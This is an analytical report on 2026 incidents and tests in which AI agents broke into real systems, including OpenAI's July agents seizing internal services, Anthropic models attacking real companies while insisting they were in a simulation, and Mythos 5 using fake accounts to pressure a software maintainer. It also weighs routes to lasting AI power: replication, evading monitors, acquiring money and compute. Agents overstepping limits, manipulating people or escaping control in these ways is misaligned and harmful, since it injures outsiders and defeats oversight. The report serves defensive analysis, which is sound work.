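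Cotra's main concern was a rogue deployment inside an AI company. Agents given impossible tasks might secretly start new agents to help them cheat. The new agents could recruit each new model the company trained, or corrupt the models' training data, while people handed more and more of the company's work to AI. Cotra thought agents were quite likely to be able to set up a hidden, lasting deployment within six months, unless companies' security improved dramatically.

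The July agents came closest to the first step of this story when they recruited newcomers, found more computing resources and passed their work on to successors. The later steps are a forecast. No agent is known to have started a hidden group of new agents or corrupted a model's training, and the investigators think the agents they studied had no permission to launch others. The agents of 19 July might have been able to launch others, but no outside investigator has published an account of that episode.

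### Power as a means

The incident is strong evidence that agents can seek power as a means to an end. To pass a test, these agents got onto the internet, took control of OpenAI's internal services and entered another company's network, though nobody had told them to do any of this. Two thirds of the agents in the sample of 100 wanted access or equipment that the group could share, and some reasoned that general capabilities would be useful to the others whatever their tasks were. Omohundro expected a chess robot to acquire resources for much the same reason. However, the agents' goals weren't random, because they came from a training process that had rewarded persistence and sometimes rewarded break-ins.

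The incident is much weaker evidence that the agents wanted lasting power. The coordinator sent a few agents into Hugging Face's systems to find out whether the company hosted the programs they had to attack, and seemed to lose interest when they found no sign that it did. When Hugging Face cut off access, one of the remaining agents decided to wait and another told the group that the route no longer worked. Several agents risked ending their own runs early. OpenAI's report describes no attempt by the agents to copy their own weights to another computer.

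However, the test gave the agents little chance to show a longer-term motive. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't pass the test and then decide whether to keep the access it had gained. To look for such a motive, researchers would need to observe agents that still control a machine after it is no longer useful for their task.

An agent's access can also outlast the agent. The agents that took administrator control of OpenAI's internal service on 13 July may have done so only to get a passing score. Six days later, agents based on another model found what earlier agents had left behind and used it to take administrator control again.

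## How far does AI hacking reach, and what stands between a break-in and lasting power?

OpenAI's July agents got deep into two companies' networks and lost most of their access within days. A more capable agent might keep its access longer. Tests and incidents from 2026 provide plenty of evidence about how well AI can break in, but much less about whether it could keep what it gained.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

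The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defences. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

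AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure, as Constantin (2026) describes in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. A security firm helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a deliberate weak path for models to find, but this one didn't. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run:

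| Model | Range | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row don't prove the model would always succeed, since one with a 78% success rate would do the same about one time in twenty. But AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

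The models were told to take control of the research division's computers, with no advice on how to do it. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges.

Several conditions made the attack easier, as Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. A setup error also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small, had no real users and kept everything on site, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services. But the models might have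 done better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a person to guide them.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a clearer limit. The model scored 100% on individual challenges in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting software flaws, but it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This may be compatible with the Zero Energy result, because "hardened" can describe very different levels of defence, and Zero Energy had nobody to respond to an attack.

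OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, and AISI considers its results consistent with that rating. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy resembles an attack of the second kind, but the network wasn't real.

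### Break-ins that nobody ordered

On a cyber range, models attack because testers instruct them to, so they need no motive of their own. However, Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

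Anthropic has disclosed four cases involving seven test runs. In each run, a Claude model had to retrieve secret information from a target machine as part of a fictional scenario. The instructions said that the model had no internet access and didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack. But somebody had misconfigured the test and left the internet connection open.

| Model | What it did | How it interpreted the situation |
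|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
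| Internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts | Decided after some checks that it was on a replica of the internet, and stopped when it realised its mistake |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. It changed its view after further experiments, in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 at different points in the record and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

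When other copies of Mythos 5 saw the same evidence one piece at a time, without the history of the task, they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic calls this pattern biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Anthropic also found recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm.

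Some of the other models were easier to stop than others. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model may have stopped by chance, since it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. These cases therefore support the narrower claim that an agent may break into a system because that helps with its task. They don't show a model collecting access for later use.

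In AISI's own incident in July, by contrast, AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. The task was again to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs by several models, of which 10 included unauthorised action against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such action in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. That would leave one case among the other models' 79 runs, so the rate differed greatly between Mythos 5 and the rest even though the task was the same.

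In the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

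Google and Meta have both confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. The reports give little evidence of either model's motive, and an agent that gets in with an exposed password hasn't shown much skill. The cases show most clearly that the tests had a route to the outside world and that some real systems were easy to enter.

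### After the break-in

Bostrom expected that an AI that excelled at hacking would gain computing power, money and freedom from confinement. To turn these into lasting power, it would have to avoid or survive detection, buy or steal enough computing power to keep running, and replace any copies that people shut down. It would also need influence over people and physical systems, because people can unplug the computers it runs on.

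METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) examined a scenario in which AI agents escape human control, earn money and use it to run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier that would stop sufficiently capable agents from multiplying on a large scale. It was analyzing what such agents might do and had not observed any doing it.

*RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from AISI, measured the abilities an AI needs to replicate itself. Its 86 tasks, divided into 20 groups, cover obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of a company, running them on new computers, and staying there. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of the groups. Models could rent computers from cloud providers and copy weights that had only simple protection, but they struggled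 with identity checks and with keeping copies running reliably.

The researchers concluded that those models posed no credible threat of self-replication. That conclusion is well over a year old, and models' hacking ability has risen steeply since. There is no result as clear as Zero Energy for the complete sequence, in which a model escapes, supports itself and survives attempts to remove it.

### Staying undetected

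AI models seem to have improved less at hiding than at breaking in. On Irregular's tests of evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although the newer model was better at finding and exploiting flaws. If an agent had to pass one such challenge every day to remain in a network, with an independent 52% chance each time, it would last five days about 4% of the time. Real networks don't test intruders on a daily schedule, but the example shows why limited skill at evasion is a bigger handicap the longer an agent has to stay.

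AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But an agent can go unnoticed for months without hiding. Anthropic didn't find the Opus 4.6 case, which dated from January, until August, even though the model had made no effort to conceal it. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but didn't include the set that contained this case. A later search of roughly 481 million found no other cases as severe.

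A model can also mislead a monitor without planning to. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after it has acted. They caught the other cases but would have missed the attack by Mythos 5, because its written reasoning led them to conclude that no real systems were involved. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

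### Computing power and money

A capable model needs expensive hardware. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 for 15.4 hours, or about $11 an hour. At that rate, running one copy continuously would cost about $260 a day, or $95,000 a year. An agent with its own hardware might pay less, but it would first have to get the hardware.

An agent could steal computing power instead, though the owner could take it back. An agent that runs only on its developer's computers is especially vulnerable, because the developer can switch them off. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's NCSC attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to widely available attack software, together with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to AI. An agent with money might be able to use the same suppliers as criminals.

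METR estimated in 2024 that agents could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market for one common kind of email fraud. At $95,000 a copy, every $100 million would keep about a thousand copies of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra running. An operation of that size would be a serious criminal organisation but tiny compared with the AI companies, which could run many more copies to defend against it.

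The incidents include only one small example of an agent trying to spend money. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. It failed, then found a free service that worked. The episode shows that an agent may look for money when a task requires it, but not that it could earn an income.

### Replacing lost copies

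If defenders keep finding copies, the agent has to make new ones at least as quickly. Suppose each copy starts another at an average rate of b a day, and defenders remove each copy at an average rate of d a day. If d is as large as b or larger, the group will eventually die out. If b is larger and the group starts with n copies, the chance that it dies out is

(d/b)ⁿ

With b at 6% and d at 5%, a group that starts with a single copy would die out about 83% of the time. A group that starts with ten would die out about 16% of the time, and one that starts with fifty almost never would. Early detection therefore helps much more than later detection, because chance alone can wipe out a small group but rarely a large one.

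The formula assumes that defenders find each copy separately. Copies of one model may use the same provider, depend on the same stolen password or behave in the same recognisable way, so a single countermeasure could remove them all. Something like this probably happened on 12 July, when a large share of OpenAI's agents stopped at the same moment.

Even the company that made a model can have difficulty finding every copy. By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that everything running on the family of research models behind the attack was shut down. The company later found another version in light use and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI doesn't suggest that this version was hiding. Outsiders would find it even harder to locate copies scattered across other people's machines.

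### People and physical systems

In AISI's incident, an agent tried to influence a person on a small scale. It needed something that only the maintainer could give, so it used fake accounts to pose as other people asking for it. To gain lasting power, an AI would have to influence people on a much larger scale and for much longer, and those people might compare what they had been told, call each other or refuse.

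AI has become better at attacking simulated physical systems. In April, Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a test range that imitates an industrial control system, though it got stuck in the office network before reaching the industrial equipment. The Decoder reports that a later Mythos model was the first to solve the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

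Disrupting a system is easier than controlling it. An agent that breaks into a power station might be able to shut it down, but would need fuel, spare parts and technicians to keep it running for its own purposes. The agent could threaten damage to make people cooperate, which is a form of power, but the threat would also give them a strong reason to disconnect the station from outside networks and run it by hand.

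An agent would need all these things together. If it had an independent 70% chance of meeting each of five requirements, it would have only a 17% chance of meeting them all. In practice, success at one makes the others easier, since money buys computing power, computing power runs more copies, and more copies can earn more money. Failure also spreads, since an agent that loses its hardware stops earning, and one that is caught may lose everything at once.

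### Institutions against speed and numbers

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI's abilities will probably keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They favour reforming institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. On this view, a model's score on a cyber range is a poor guide to the damage it will do, because banks, police forces and software companies will respond.

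Others doubt that institutions can respond quickly enough. OpenAI concluded from the July attack that organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction or will be slowed by the attacker's limited attention. A team of agents can try many approaches at once and share whatever works. At $168 a run, $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 attempts like those on Zero Energy. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI could transform attack and defence within months.

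Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argues that AI helps attackers more because defenders can't yet use it as freely. An attacker can let an agent experiment on somebody else's network, while a company has to worry that its own agent will break something customers depend on.

Some evidence favours the defenders. Major software companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and developers of Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Epoch AI mentions a related argument by sceptics, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its release brought no catastrophe.

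But a fix only protects customers once they install it. Suppose attackers need 10 days to exploit a newly discovered flaw, the software's makers need 10 days to fix it, and customers take another 20 days to install the fix. Customers are then exposed for 20 days. If AI makes attackers and programmers ten times faster but customers still take 20 days, the attack is ready on day 1 and the fix is installed on day 21, so customers are still exposed for 20 days. If AI also helps people find ten times as many flaws, there will be ten times as many of these periods. If customers also became ten times faster, each period would shrink to 2 days.

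The slow pace of organisations can help an attacker, even though Kapoor and colleagues expect it to limit AI's effects. Organisations take time to adopt useful AI tools, but they also take time to install updates, replace old machines and train staff. This strengthens the researchers' case for investing in resilience, but the slowness itself offers little protection.

In September and early November, officials had seen no rise in attacks to match the rise in known flaws. By 24 November, the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with attackers using already available tools to exploit familiar weaknesses. This supports the agency's view in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed and scale but unlikely to change their goals. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's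 offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in AI changes the risks for every organisation.

People used AI to carry out those attacks, so the attacks are little evidence of whether an AI could gain power for itself. A thief can leave with the money before the owner responds, but an agent that wants lasting power has to survive repeated responses from defenders who learn from each attempt. Speed and numbers may help it succeed at first but not later, unless it uses the time to gain something that people can't easily take back.

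### Removing the reason to break in

Most of the July agents' discussions were about tasks that no model had ever solved. Developers could reduce the pressure to cheat by checking that every task has a permitted solution. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but says the scale of its training and the unreliability of its systems make it hard to guarantee that every task can be solved as intended. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality, but it has since added such a test.

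Developers can also make it worthwhile to stop. Suppose a task is impossible by permitted means, a successful hack earns 10 points, and a model that reports the problem earns a smaller reward. The earlier formula for when a break-in is worth the risk gives these results:

| Reward for reporting the problem | Reward if the model's hack fails | Chance of success that makes hacking worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
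| 0 | 0 | Any chance at all |
| 1 | 0 | Above 10% |
| 5 | 0 | Above 50% |
| 1 | −10 | Above 55% |

A large reward for stopping may also make the model give up on tasks that are merely difficult. If it got 5 points for stopping and 10 for an honest solution, it would do better to abandon any task it had less than a 50% chance of solving. With only 1 point for stopping, that threshold falls to 10%. A small reward for stopping and a heavy penalty for hacking therefore discourage break-ins without making the model give up so easily. But the penalty works only if the grader notices the hack, and training against the misconduct it notices could teach a model to hide other misconduct.

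These figures also assume that the model seeks reward. A reckless model that continues out of habit might ignore a chance to stop, but it should still have that chance. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

### Independent layers and production settings

OpenAI recommends several independent layers of security, so that an intruder has to defeat all of them. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.1% of attacks get past all three. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a weakness that all three share, about 5% get through. For example, if all three rely on a model's written reasoning, they could all miss an attack because the model mistakenly wrote that it was in a simulation.

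OpenAI has since put high-risk research runs behind two separate layers of network controls and expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also describes monitoring complete runs and requiring a model to pass an alignment test before internal use.

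Newer models may need less restraint. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

The largest reported reduction came from changing a model's instructions and the software around it. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task while attempting the same kind of hacking challenge. It compared the simple instructions it uses for research with the instructions and software in its Codex coding product, which encourage a model to stay within bounds and avoid harm. In preliminary experiments, the Codex setup could cut the rate of these compromises to less than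 1% of the rate under the research instructions. Separately, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each of the July runs that OpenAI tested.

A hundredfold reduction still leaves some cases when enough agents are running. If half of 1,000 runs would have attacked an outside system under the research settings, about five would still do so under the production settings. In July, a single agent's request for help started a discussion that drew in about 1,200 others. The production settings also help only when they are switched on, and they were not switched on in July.
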